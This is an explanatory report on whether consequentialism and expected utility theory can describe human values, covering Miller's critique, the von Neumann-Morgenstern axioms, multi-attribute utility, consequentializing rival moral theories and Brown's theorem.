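# Are consequentialism and expected utility enough to describe the variety of human values?

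## The question and the terms it needs

Consequentialism is the moral view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It holds that a rational person compares options by the average value of their possible results, weighted by likelihood. In 2022 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked why anyone should need more than these two theories to understand the variety of human values. He called them the standard theoretical foundations of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

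Miller thought that people do need more. He complained that within standard utility theory, there is no fundamental difference between preferring a certain flavor of jelly bean and keeping a sacred Muslim taboo against pork, since each comes down to a preference of some strength for one thing over another. He saw the same problem with vegans, who may avoid animal products for their health, for ethical reasons or because of an allergy. He conceded that the language of utility often fits human decisions after the fact and has been useful in economics and game theory, but he rejected utility theory as an account of human psychology.

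Miller was thinking of the variety within a single person's values. Individuals and cultures also differ in what they value, but an economist can handle that by giving each person a separate set of numbers. Miller's example is a working mother who likes chocolate croissants, promotions at work, going to Mass on Sundays and her baby being safe. If someone knew exactly how much each of these matters to her, would it help to know also that one is a food preference and another a religious value? Miller's answer depends on the existence of *value types*, which are classes of values, such as tastes, taboos or loyalties, that people learn, weigh or defend in a distinctive way.

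The opposing view, which this report calls the *sufficiency claim*, is that consequentialism and expected utility theory together are enough to describe human values. Miller attributes something like it to other people, chiefly researchers who want AI systems to act on human values, but he cites nobody who holds it. He attributes even the question about the two foundations to an imagined, impatient reader. It is therefore worth checking whether any effective altruists actually defend the claim.

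### Outcomes, utilities and basic values

The definition of consequentialism doesn't specify what makes one outcome better than another. *Utilitarianism* is the version in which the better outcome is the one with the greater total wellbeing. Other consequentialists also count equality, knowledge or beauty. Since nobody knows for certain how an act will turn out, many consequentialists borrow from the theory of choice and judge an act by its expected good instead of its outcome. *Effective Altruism and Utilitarianism*, an online essay, describes the classic form of the view as one in which an act is right if no alternative open to the person has greater expected good.

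A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If option A can lead to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u is the utility function, then

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a family is choosing between a restaurant lunch and a picnic. The restaurant has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, while the picnic has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 1 if it rains. With a 30 percent chance of rain, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, so the family should choose it. With a 60 percent chance, its expected utility falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and the restaurant is the better choice.

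These numbers record preferences, including how much risk a person will accept for a better result. They don't have to track happiness. If a woman would rather keep a promise and be miserable than break it and be content, her utility function gives the miserable outcome the higher number. Utilitarians often use "utility" to mean wellbeing instead, which causes a good deal of confusion. A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

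*Value monism* is the view that there is one basic value, and *value pluralism* is the view that there are several. A utilitarian who holds that only wellbeing matters in itself is a monist. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by both wellbeing and equality is a pluralist. Expected utility theory is compatible with either view. The sufficiency claim allows for many values as long as they all fit into one ranking of outcomes, so a long list of human values doesn't refute it. To refute it, Miller has to show that values of different types work differently and that a single ranking loses the difference.

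### Three senses of "describe"

A *normative* theory is a standard for how people should act, and a *descriptive* theory is an account of what people do, value or judge. The same formula can serve as either. A philosopher may hold that everyone ought to maximize expected utility and admit that hardly anyone does, so a good argument for the normative theory is no evidence for the descriptive one. Miller's question is descriptive. But "describe" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement depends on which of three things a person means by it.

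To *reproduce* someone's values is to match their known choices or verdicts. Suppose a man never eats pork because his religion forbids it, and an observer records what he orders for lunch every day for a year. A utility function that gives each pork dish a lower number than anything else on the menu will match the whole record. This is a modest achievement, because the same function also fits a man who avoids pork only because he hates the taste.

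To *explain* is to give the reasons or causes behind the choices. The first man avoids pork because he believes God has forbidden it, and the second avoids it because he dislikes the taste. A function built from the lunch record does not include either reason.

To *predict* is to foresee choices that are not yet in the record. If both men are offered a strawberry sweet set with pork gelatin, the man who hates the taste of pork will probably eat it, since it tastes of strawberry. The religious man will probably refuse it if he knows what is in it. He will probably refuse a glass of wine too, although the lunch record doesn't include wine. An observer who knows that he avoids pork because of a religious taboo can guess these refusals in advance, but an observer who has only the numbers from the lunch record cannot. The second observer can add sweets and wine to the function once the man has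 refused them, but the function then only reproduces choices already in the record.

### What effective altruists say about their foundations

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and acting on the findings. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, led the Centre for Effective Altruism's work on its definition. As a working assumption, "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The maximizing applies only to resources a person has already set aside for doing good, and the definition contains no rule about how much that should be.

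MacAskill's account of effective altruism has very little in common with the sufficiency claim. He compares his task to engineering a useful concept, and denies that he is describing a fundamental aspect of morality or that effective altruism is a complete account of the moral life. Unlike utilitarianism, he says, effective altruism does not require people always to sacrifice their own interests for the greater benefit of others, does not permit every means to a good end, and does not equate the good with the sum of wellbeing. Someone who thinks that art or wild nature has value in itself can take part, although the project's working assumption leaves such values out. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 52.5 percent wanted the definition to include impartiality and welfarism (the view that only wellbeing makes outcomes good), and 25 percent did not.

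Some people inside the movement find the official definition too thin. The forum post *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* calls it odd to leave out all claims about what people morally should do, when a shared belief in the importance of morality distinguishes the movement in practice. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, the philosopher Chong-Ming Lim takes up Iason Gabriel's distinction between thin and thick versions of effective altruism. The thin version holds only that people should do the most good on the basis of good evidence. The thick version adds a broadly consequentialist morality, a welfarist view of value and a preference for tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomized trials.

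Lim argues that effective altruists, under criticism, have conceded that supporters may hold different moral views, back different causes and use different methods of assessing evidence. He doubts that they have accepted the consequences of these concessions. Effective altruists like to point out that training one guide dog costs about $40,000 to $50,000, while $20 to $100 can keep a person in a poor country from developing trachoma, a disease that causes blindness. Lim replies that if many moral views are admissible, the donor to the guide dog charity may have made no mistake and may simply value different things. He also suspects that some non-consequentialist theories cannot easily accommodate the idea of doing the *most* good, which would limit the range of moral views that effective altruism can admit. The thick version does contain the first of Miller's two foundations, but it is still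 a view about what people should do with their money.

The blogger ozymandias (2025) is blunter, and in *Welfarist, Maximizing Consequentialism (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* classes effective altruism as welfarist, maximizing consequentialism. On this account everyone is a little consequentialist, welfarist and maximizing, but effective altruists follow these intuitions all the way, while other people mix them with many more. The rest of the argument does not support the sufficiency claim. Ozymandias holds that most people draw their moral intuitions from several sources, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and that effective altruists stand out by ranking care far above the others. Even effective altruists, on this view, usually think it wrong to murder an innocent person for the sake of good consequences. The post's example of a morality that is *not* consequentialist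 is Jewish dietary law, which believers keep because the rules say so, without weighing it against the taste of a bacon cheeseburger. This is Miller's pork taboo in another religion, so even a writer who equates effective altruism with consequentialism treats such a taboo as something consequentialism does not cover.

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether effective altruists differ from other people in this way. Law and colleagues gave moral questionnaires to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar members of the general population. The effective altruists agreed more strongly than either other group that one should help wherever the benefit is greatest, and they were more willing to accept harming a few people to benefit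 many. They put less weight on reciprocity, deference to authority and loyalty to family. The three groups did not differ on care, which Law and colleagues attribute to nearly everyone agreeing that harm is bad. So ozymandias is about half right, since effective altruists stand out more for their weaker attachment to some of the other values than for a stronger concern for care. Questionnaire answers are evidence only about the first sense of "describe", which is reproducing people's stated verdicts. In that sense, a consequentialist theory seems to fit effective altruists better than the public.

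Most respondents to surveys of the movement favor consequentialism. MacAskill reports that in 2017, 52.8 percent leaned toward utilitarianism and 12.6 percent toward some other form of consequentialism. Only 5.2 percent chose virtue ethics, which puts good character first, and 3.9 percent deontology, on which some duties hold whatever the outcome. The remaining 25.5 percent had no opinion or did not know the terms. Two years later, Rethink Charity (2019) found that 80.7 percent identified with consequentialism, which appears to be the latest figure for the movement as a whole. The rise may mean little, since the 2019 survey offered four answers and the 2017 results list five. Neither sample was random, and the 2019 survey, with 2,513 valid responses, mainly reached people who follow the movement's own media. MacAskill also cautions that respondents may have understood the terms differently.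 One told him that he had taken utilitarianism to mean any moral theory that a utility function can represent, which conflates Miller's two foundations.

People who call themselves consequentialists in a survey are saying what they think is right, without claiming that the theory covers everything they care about. For example, in a poll of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported in *What do staff at CEA believe*, about a third of respondents were "very consequentialist", but many others said they lean that way when choosing projects at work and take a more ordinary approach to daily life.

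The closest match to Miller's pairing is an argument for utilitarianism that MacAskill gave in a podcast interview, which *On the Philosophical Foundations of EA* quotes at length. In the argument, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi, a self-interested person chooses how to arrange a society of n people without knowing which of them they will be, with an equal chance of being each. If they follow expected utility theory, they will maximize (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, where each u is how well one person's life goes. For a fixed number of people, maximizing this average also maximizes total welfare, which is what utilitarians recommend. The essay objects that the set-up assumes its conclusion, because the person is choosing how to distribute welfare. It argues that if they were choosing which rights to write into a constitution, the same ignorance would lead them to equal rights and protection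 for minorities.

Whoever is right about that, the argument is about how a society ought to be arranged. Elsewhere in the interview, MacAskill says that common sense has endorsed abominable things in the past and probably still does, and that he wants a moral view that criticizes it. This is evidence that he isn't defending the sufficiency claim, at least for moral verdicts, because a theory that corrects people's ordinary judgments can't also reproduce them.

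## What a single utility function can represent

Effective altruists don't defend the sufficiency claim, so the best case for its expected-utility half has to come from economists and decision theorists. That case starts from a theorem about lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on known chances. The prizes can be anything a person cares about, including a croissant, a promotion or the safety of a child. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences among lotteries obey four axioms, that person chooses exactly as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

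### The four axioms

*Completeness* is the axiom that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner choosing between soup and salad can say which she would rather have, or that she doesn't mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives a harder choice, between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers doubt that everyone must either prefer one of these outcomes or be indifferent.

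*Transitivity* is the axiom that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, also likes tea at least as much as milk. The usual defense of it is the *money pump*. Suppose a man prefers a blue coat to a green one, the green to a brown one, and the brown to the blue. If he owns the blue coat, he will pay a dollar to swap it for the brown, another to swap the brown for the green, and a third to swap the green for the blue. He then has the coat he started with and three dollars less.

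*Continuity* is the axiom that, however bad an outcome is, something can outweigh a small enough chance of it. Many people would say that they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death. This example makes the axiom more plausible than it first sounds, although some people say that they would not give up certain values for any amount of money, or accept even a tiny chance of losing them.

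*Independence* is the axiom that a preference between two options stays the same when the options become prizes in otherwise identical lotteries. Suppose a host will toss a coin to decide dessert. On tails everyone gets ice cream, and on heads each guest gets the cake or fruit they asked for beforehand. A guest who prefers cake to fruit should ask for cake, because the ice cream on tails is the same either way. Many people violate this seemingly obvious axiom in a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

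Decision theorists mostly defend the axioms as standards of rationality, but the sufficiency claim requires people's actual preferences to obey them, at least roughly. If a person's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to every outcome, and the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The converse also holds, so no utility function can represent someone who violates even one axiom as maximizing expected utility.

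### From preferences to numbers

Suppose someone planning a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, but choices under risk also depend on the distances between the numbers. Say that one coin toss has prizes with utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has prizes with utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the first toss is better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, but it raises the second toss's average to 5 and makes that toss the better choice.

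Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926, gets the distances from the lotteries themselves. Set the best outcome, Cardiff, at 1 and the worst, Amsterdam, at 0. Then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a chance p of Cardiff and 1 − p of Amsterdam. If p is close to 1, they will take the lottery, and if it is close to 0, they will take Bangkok. Continuity guarantees some p in between at which they are indifferent. Suppose it is 3/4. Then

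u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

This single number is enough to predict the person's choices among all lotteries over the three cities. Suppose they can have either a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam or a 40 percent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the gamble on Cardiff has 0.4, so they should take the gamble on Cardiff. If they take the coin toss, either the measurement was wrong or their preferences violate an axiom. Predicting choices that involve a fourth city, such as Dublin, would require measuring its utility too.

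The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If someone is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, we can put Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, or put them at 1, 4 and 5. Both scales represent the same choices, so the numbers don't measure how strongly anyone feels. Two people can both be indifferent between Bangkok and this gamble even if one loves Cardiff and finds Amsterdam unbearable, while the other finds all three cities bad and Amsterdam slightly worse. The theorem alone doesn't justify adding one person's utility to another's, as a utilitarian has to do.

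Outside games of chance, people seldom know the odds. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for people who rely on their own beliefs about how likely each outcome is. If a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, an observer can work out both her probabilities and her utilities from them. For example, if she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must think heads more likely. Savage's theorem greatly strengthens the case for expected utility because it covers nearly every decision a person faces.

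### Several values in one function

None of this requires a person to have only one value. Take Miller's working mother, and suppose that she is choosing between two jobs and cares about pay, evenings at home with her baby, and Sundays free for Mass. A *multi-attribute utility function* combines separate scores for each of these. In the simplest version, which is additive,

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

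Here each xᵢ is the amount of one attribute, each uᵢ scores that attribute from 0 to 1, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 1, with scores rising evenly across its range. Pay ranges from $50,000 to $90,000, evenings at home from none to five a week, and free Sundays from none to four a month. She weights pay at 0.4, evenings at 0.4 and Sundays at 0.2. A school job pays $60,000 and leaves her four evenings a week and every Sunday. A hospital job pays $80,000 and leaves her two evenings a week and two Sundays a month.

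| | Pay | Evenings | Sundays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Hospital | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.56 |

She should take the school job. If the hospital raised its offer to $86,000, its total would reach 0.62 and she would be indifferent. Above that, she should take the hospital job. The weights also imply exchange rates between her values. A $10,000 raise is worth 0.1 and one free Sunday a month is worth 0.05, so she would give up one free Sunday a month for any raise over $5,000 a year. The function can represent the value she places on Mass, even though it is religious, if she would really make that trade. But if the suggestion offends her, the function misrepresents her values, even if it ranks the jobs correctly.

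The additive formula does assume that her values don't interact when she takes risks. Compare a coin toss between the best pay with every Sunday free and the worst pay with none, and a coin toss between the best pay with no Sundays and the worst pay with all of them. Each toss gives her an even chance of good pay and an even chance of free Sundays, so on the additive formula she should be indifferent. A cautious person may well prefer the toss that guarantees one of the two. For two values, a more flexible formula allows for this:

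u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If k₁ and k₂ add up to more than 1, the last term is negative and the function favors having at least one good thing for certain. So one function can represent several values even when they depend on one another. It can also predict her choice among new jobs if they differ only in pay, evenings and Sundays.

### Same tastes, different prices

So far each person has had a separate utility function. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) went much further and proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. People usually take the title, Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that tastes differ and argument cannot change them. Stigler and Becker preferred to think that nobody argues over tastes for the same reason nobody argues over the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for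 everyone and will still be there next year. On this view, when two people behave differently, the economist should keep looking for a difference in their incomes or the prices they face.

The argument depends on a broad notion of price. People use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want, such as the enjoyment of music, and the *shadow price* of enjoyment is what one more unit costs a particular person to produce. For music, Stigler and Becker derive

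shadow price = w/MP − A

where w is the hourly wage, MP is the enjoyment that one more hour of listening produces, and A is the value of the listening time that today's practice will save later. Leave A aside, and suppose that a novice and an experienced listener both earn $20 an hour. If the novice needs two hours for as much enjoyment as the other gets in one, it costs $40 a unit for the novice and $20 for the experienced listener. People who have heard a lot of good music want to hear more of it, on this account, because enjoying it has become cheaper for them. Their taste for it hasn't changed.

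Heroin works the other way. Each use reduces the capacity for later euphoria, so the price of euphoria rises and the user gets less of it. But if the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its price, they will take more heroin to get it. Stigler and Becker therefore predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use, and a tax on a beneficially addictive good a relatively large one.

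Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains custom by the time and effort it takes to make decisions. Suppose a shopper returns to the same supplier r times before comparing prices again. If a comparison takes time worth C, the good costs p, and the price drifts upward by a fraction d with each purchase, the best r is approximately √(2C/(dp)). With a comparison that takes $9 worth of time, a $10 good and a drift of 5 percent, r = √(18/0.5) = 6. The shopper seems to be acting out of habit but is saving effort. Similarly, old people may keep to traditional ways after a permanent change in their surroundings, even if they are no more attached to tradition than the young, because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

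If Stigler and Becker are right, Miller's value types are mostly unnecessary even for explanation and prediction. But they present their thesis as an assumption that can't be proved directly and should be judged by its results. They also admit that anyone can think of behavior it does not yet explain, such as why few Jews farm. In a footnote, they give a colleague's answer, that a people often forced to flee will invest in skills they can carry instead of land, but add that someone might ask the more basic question of why these people are Jews and not Christians or Muslims. They leave that question unanswered, and in their conclusion they welcome explanations from any discipline of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (Rosenberg, 2009), considers tastes indispensable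 to microeconomics, because in that theory preferences and expectations together determine choice.

The pork taboo tests how much this approach can explain. An economist who holds tastes fixed might say that a Muslim and his non-Muslim neighbor both want their community's respect, and that the Muslim would lose more of it by eating pork. If so, he should be more willing to eat pork abroad, where nobody he knows will find out. If he still refuses, the economist can add a private penalty, such as guilt or fear of God. We can observe that penalty only through the refusal itself, so adding it protects the theory but predicts nothing. It also brings the religious value back into the explanation as a penalty.

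### The last apple

A similar problem arises over what counts as an outcome. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's ranking of "apple" and "nothing" reverses, so no single utility function over those two outcomes can represent both choices, yet the guest is not confused. Sen calls this *menu dependence*, since the preference between two options depends on what else is available. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) makes the more general point that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it.

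The standard reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. The philosopher John Broome holds that if the context of a choice affects how a person sees an option, the option's description should include it, and if it has no effect, it cannot be a reason for choosing differently. On this view, the guest faces three outcomes: taking one of two apples, taking nothing, and taking the last apple. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 then reproduce both choices. The reply is a good one, because taking the last apple and leaving someone else without fruit is a different act from taking one of two. It also shows that a utility function can represent politeness, which matters for the sufficiency claim.

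But this reply needs a limit, because the man with the three coats could use it too. He could insist that a blue coat chosen over a green one is a different outcome from a blue coat turned down for a brown one. His preferences would then no longer form a cycle, and no one could ever be shown to violate transitivity. An obvious limit is to treat two outcomes as different only when the difference matters to the person. It matters to the guest, because politeness depends on how many apples are left. But to apply this limit, an observer has to learn why the guest left the apple, either from the guest or from knowing table manners, and so needs the explanation before writing down the utility function.

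Finer descriptions also create comparisons that nobody could face as real choices. No single basket offers both "the last apple" and "one of two apples", but the theorem requires a preference between them and among all lotteries over them. Savage's theorem has the same difficulty, because its options include one that leads to a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain.

### A function that fits every record

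At its limit, redescription treats everything a person does as a single outcome. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of acts a woman performed last year and 0 to every other sequence. Every act she performed maximized this function, whatever her values were and even if she had none. We can define such a function just as well for a man who decides everything by rolling dice, or for a stone.

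Such a degenerate function reproduces her behavior perfectly, but it can't explain or predict it. As an explanation of why she went to Mass, it is circular, because going to Mass belonged to the sequence with utility 1 only because she went. It can't predict what she will do next because countless functions fit everything she did up to December 31 but differ about January 1, and the record gives no reason to choose among them. To include January in the sequence, an observer would already have to know what she will do. Since a function of this kind exists for any behavior, its existence for hers reveals nothing about her. The holiday function, by contrast, could have been wrong. It ruled out taking the coin toss over the gamble on Cardiff, and it could do so only because "Bangkok" counted as the same outcome in every lottery.

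Some economists treat preferences as a summary of choices. Completeness then holds automatically, because a person who has to choose always ends up with something. But Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging, so a choice does not show that the chooser had a settled ranking. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, which makes the axioms substantive claims about a person's mind. On this view, the theorem shows only that suitable numbers exist, not that they correspond to anything that caused the choice. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that such theorems cannot explain what degrees of belief and utilities are or justify the rule of maximizing expected utility (2011, listed in the references of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative theories of rational choice*, 2017).

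Even a much less extreme function can fit the same choices as its opposite. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a formula that researchers often use to infer people's preferences from behavior, on which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect maximizing. Reversing the sign of both β and every utility leaves their product unchanged, so the formula fits a person's choices equally well whether she reliably pursues what she wants or wants the opposite and reliably thwarts herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that even a preference for simpler models of decision-making can't rule out such absurd readings. People reject them anyway because they assume a good deal about human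 beings before looking at the data.

A defender of expected utility can accept all this and reply that no scientist uses the degenerate function. In practice, economists fix a short list of outcomes in advance, hold the utilities constant, and test the result on new choices, as in the holiday and job examples. That is a fair reply, but economists still have to decide which outcomes to group together when they make the list. The man who hates the taste of pork would class the strawberry sweet with other sweets, while the man who keeps the taboo would class it with bacon. The expected utility formula works equally well with either grouping, so choosing between them requires knowing what kind of value each man has.

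## Rewriting rival moralities as something to maximize

A utility function can represent a guest's politeness if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate outcome. Consequentialists can treat moral rules similarly. Many people think it wrong to break a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and ozymandias's example of a non-consequentialist morality was Jewish dietary law. A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that such people do rank outcomes, and rank broken promises and forbidden meals very low. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*, which means building a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts as a rival moral theory. If it works for every moral view people hold, consequentialism can at least reproduce their moral verdicts.

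### The recipe

The philosopher Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes the procedure as taking whatever is relevant under the rival theory to whether an act is right, and insisting that it is relevant to how outcomes rank. Another philosopher, James Dreier, described much the same procedure in 1993, using promises as his example.

Suppose a moral view forbids breaking promises. The consequentializer first identifies what makes an act wrong on this view, which is that it breaks a promise. She then counts everything that would be true if the person did the act as part of its outcome, including the fact that he broke his promise, whereas utilitarians usually count only what the act causes, such as a friend's disappointment. This lets her rank an outcome with a broken promise below an otherwise equal outcome without one, though she still has to decide how far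 below.

Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to the airport. Keeping the promise would produce 50 units of wellbeing and breaking it would produce 55, so a utilitarian would tell her to break it. If a broken promise subtracts 20 units from the value of an outcome, breaking it is worth only 35, and she should keep it. She may still break it if that would produce more than 70 units of wellbeing, which is roughly the way many people think about promises.

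If someone thinks that no amount of good excuses a broken promise, any fixed number is too small. Dreier therefore gives promise-breaking *lexical priority*, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. Every outcome in which the woman keeps her promise then ranks above every outcome in which she breaks it. Wellbeing only decides between two outcomes if she keeps her promise in both or breaks it in both.

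This lexical ranking gives the right verdicts when she knows what each act will lead to. But it violates expected utility theory's continuity axiom, which requires that a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough chance of a broken promise. Under this ranking no chance is small enough, so no ordinary utility function can represent the ranking. Replacing the 20 with infinity doesn't help. If every option carries some chance of a broken promise, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and a one-in-a-million risk ranks the same as near certainty. A consequentialist can therefore represent an absolute rule, but only by giving up continuity.

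### One promise against two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a harder case. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. According to common sense, he should keep it. But if each broken promise lowers the value of an outcome by 20 units, one broken promise lowers it by 20 and two lower it by 40, so to maximize value Abe should break his. Raising the weight to 1,000 makes no difference, since two broken promises are still worse than one.

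The usual solution, which Sen proposed in the 1980s, is an *evaluator-relative* ranking, in which the order of outcomes depends on who is ranking them. A bystander may prefer one broken promise to two, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can reasonably prefer two broken promises by other people to one of his own. Suppose his ranking assigns a badness of 50 to breaking his own promise and 20 to each promise someone else breaks. The total is then 40 if he keeps his promise and 50 if he breaks it, so he should keep it. In Bert's ranking, breaking one of Bert's own promises has a badness of 50. With these numbers, Abe should still break his promise to prevent three other people from breaking theirs, which would total 60. If he thinks he should keep it however many other people break theirs, he has to give lexical priority to his own promises alone.

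Some cases need a ranking that also changes over time. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) discusses a variant of the well-known case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In this variant, the person who could push him is the villain who started the trolley, and who would then commit one murder instead of five. If pushing the man is still wrong, the villain's ranking has to put extra weight on a murder committed now, and tomorrow that weight has to shift to tomorrow's murders.

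Common sense also lets people do less than the best. Suppose someone has two opioid tablets and needs both to relieve a moderate pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one tablet each. It seems permissible either to take both or to give them away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory called *Schefflerian utilitarianism* that allows this by using two rankings. One counts only other people's wellbeing, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies the agent's own by ten. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, taking the tablets scores 0 for others and 10 on the weighted total, while giving them away scores 2 on each. Neither act ranks higher on both, so both are permissible. The number ten is arbitrary, as the encyclopedia notes.

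### Three motives

*Earnest* consequentializers, such as Sen and Portmore, find it compelling that one may always bring about the best outcome, if outcomes are ranked properly. But they reject many of utilitarianism's verdicts, such as that one may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. To find a theory that keeps the compelling idea and avoids such verdicts, they adjust their judgments about what people should prefer and what people should do until the two fit, rather than mechanically copying a rival theory. Suppose a rival theory requires a father to turn his daughter in to the police, but it seems that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. An earnest consequentializer may decide that the rival theory is wrong about this case.

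*Notational* consequentializers, such as Dreier, think that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are one view in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. They can mechanically rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This method guarantees the same verdicts, provided that the rival theory's own judgments of better and worse don't run in a circle. But it resembles the degenerate utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a person did. Anyone who uses it must know the theory's verdict on a case before ranking the outcomes.

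*Pragmatic* consequentializers use the rewriting as a tool. The philosopher Seth Lazar turns the verdicts of his own duty-based (deontological) theory into a ranking, then uses decision theory to work out what the theory implies when people don't know the results of their acts. The pragmatic version is the most useful for prediction because it extends known verdicts to new cases.

However, it may extend them wrongly. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder discusses a question that other pragmatic consequentializers ask deontologists: how should one rank an act that has an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or being morally neutral? A follower of Immanuel Kant may judge acts by the principle a person acts on. That principle is the same however things turn out, so the Kantian will say that no such act exists.

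Schroeder also points out that the earnest and notational arguments are incompatible. Earnest consequentializers claim that their version of a theory is more attractive than the original, which can't be true if the two are the same theory, as notational consequentializers claim.

### What one ranking cannot reproduce

Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that some moral theories have no consequentialist counterpart if consequentialism means maximizing exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds. Some philosophers suspect that every moral theory has one, which would leave consequentialism with no content. A possible world is a complete way things might be, including the act itself. Suppose that person i must choose from a finite set of worlds A, and let Rᵢ(A) be the worlds in A that a moral theory permits them to bring about. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if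 there is exactly one complete ranking for which Rᵢ(A) is always the set of worlds in A that are at least as good as every other in A. He sets aside uncertainty and the question of why acts are right, so his result is only about whether a ranking can reproduce a theory's verdicts.

Brown shows that consequentialism in this sense is equivalent to three conditions taken together:

- *Agent neutrality*: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so any two people who face the same options may do the same things.
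- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so a person always has at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

A theory that maximizes a single ranking clearly meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks any two worlds by which of them the theory permits when they are the only options. Because the theory allows no dilemmas, it always permits at least one of the two, so the ranking is complete.

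He then has to show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is worse than x, and someone must choose among all three. World z is wrong, because x dominates it. World y must be wrong too, since if y were right and z wrong, z would also be wrong in a choice between y and z alone, which it isn't because z is at least as good as y. By the same reasoning, x is wrong. That leaves no permissible option, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas. Agent neutrality then makes the ranking the same for everyone, and dominance ensures that it gives the right verdicts in larger sets of options.

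Abe's view of promises violates agent neutrality. In one possible world only Abe breaks a promise, and in another only Bert does. If each man must avoid breaking his own promise, each must choose the world in which the other man breaks a promise.

An absolute ban on breaking promises can create a dilemma. Suppose a man has carelessly promised two people to be in two different cities at noon. Whatever he does, he will break a promise, so everything he can do is wrong.

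Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a *satisficing* version of utilitarianism, on which people must do well enough but not necessarily the best they can. An act is right if it produces at least 80% as much total wellbeing as any alternative would.

| Wellbeing of the three options | Threshold | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 0.8 × 120 = 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
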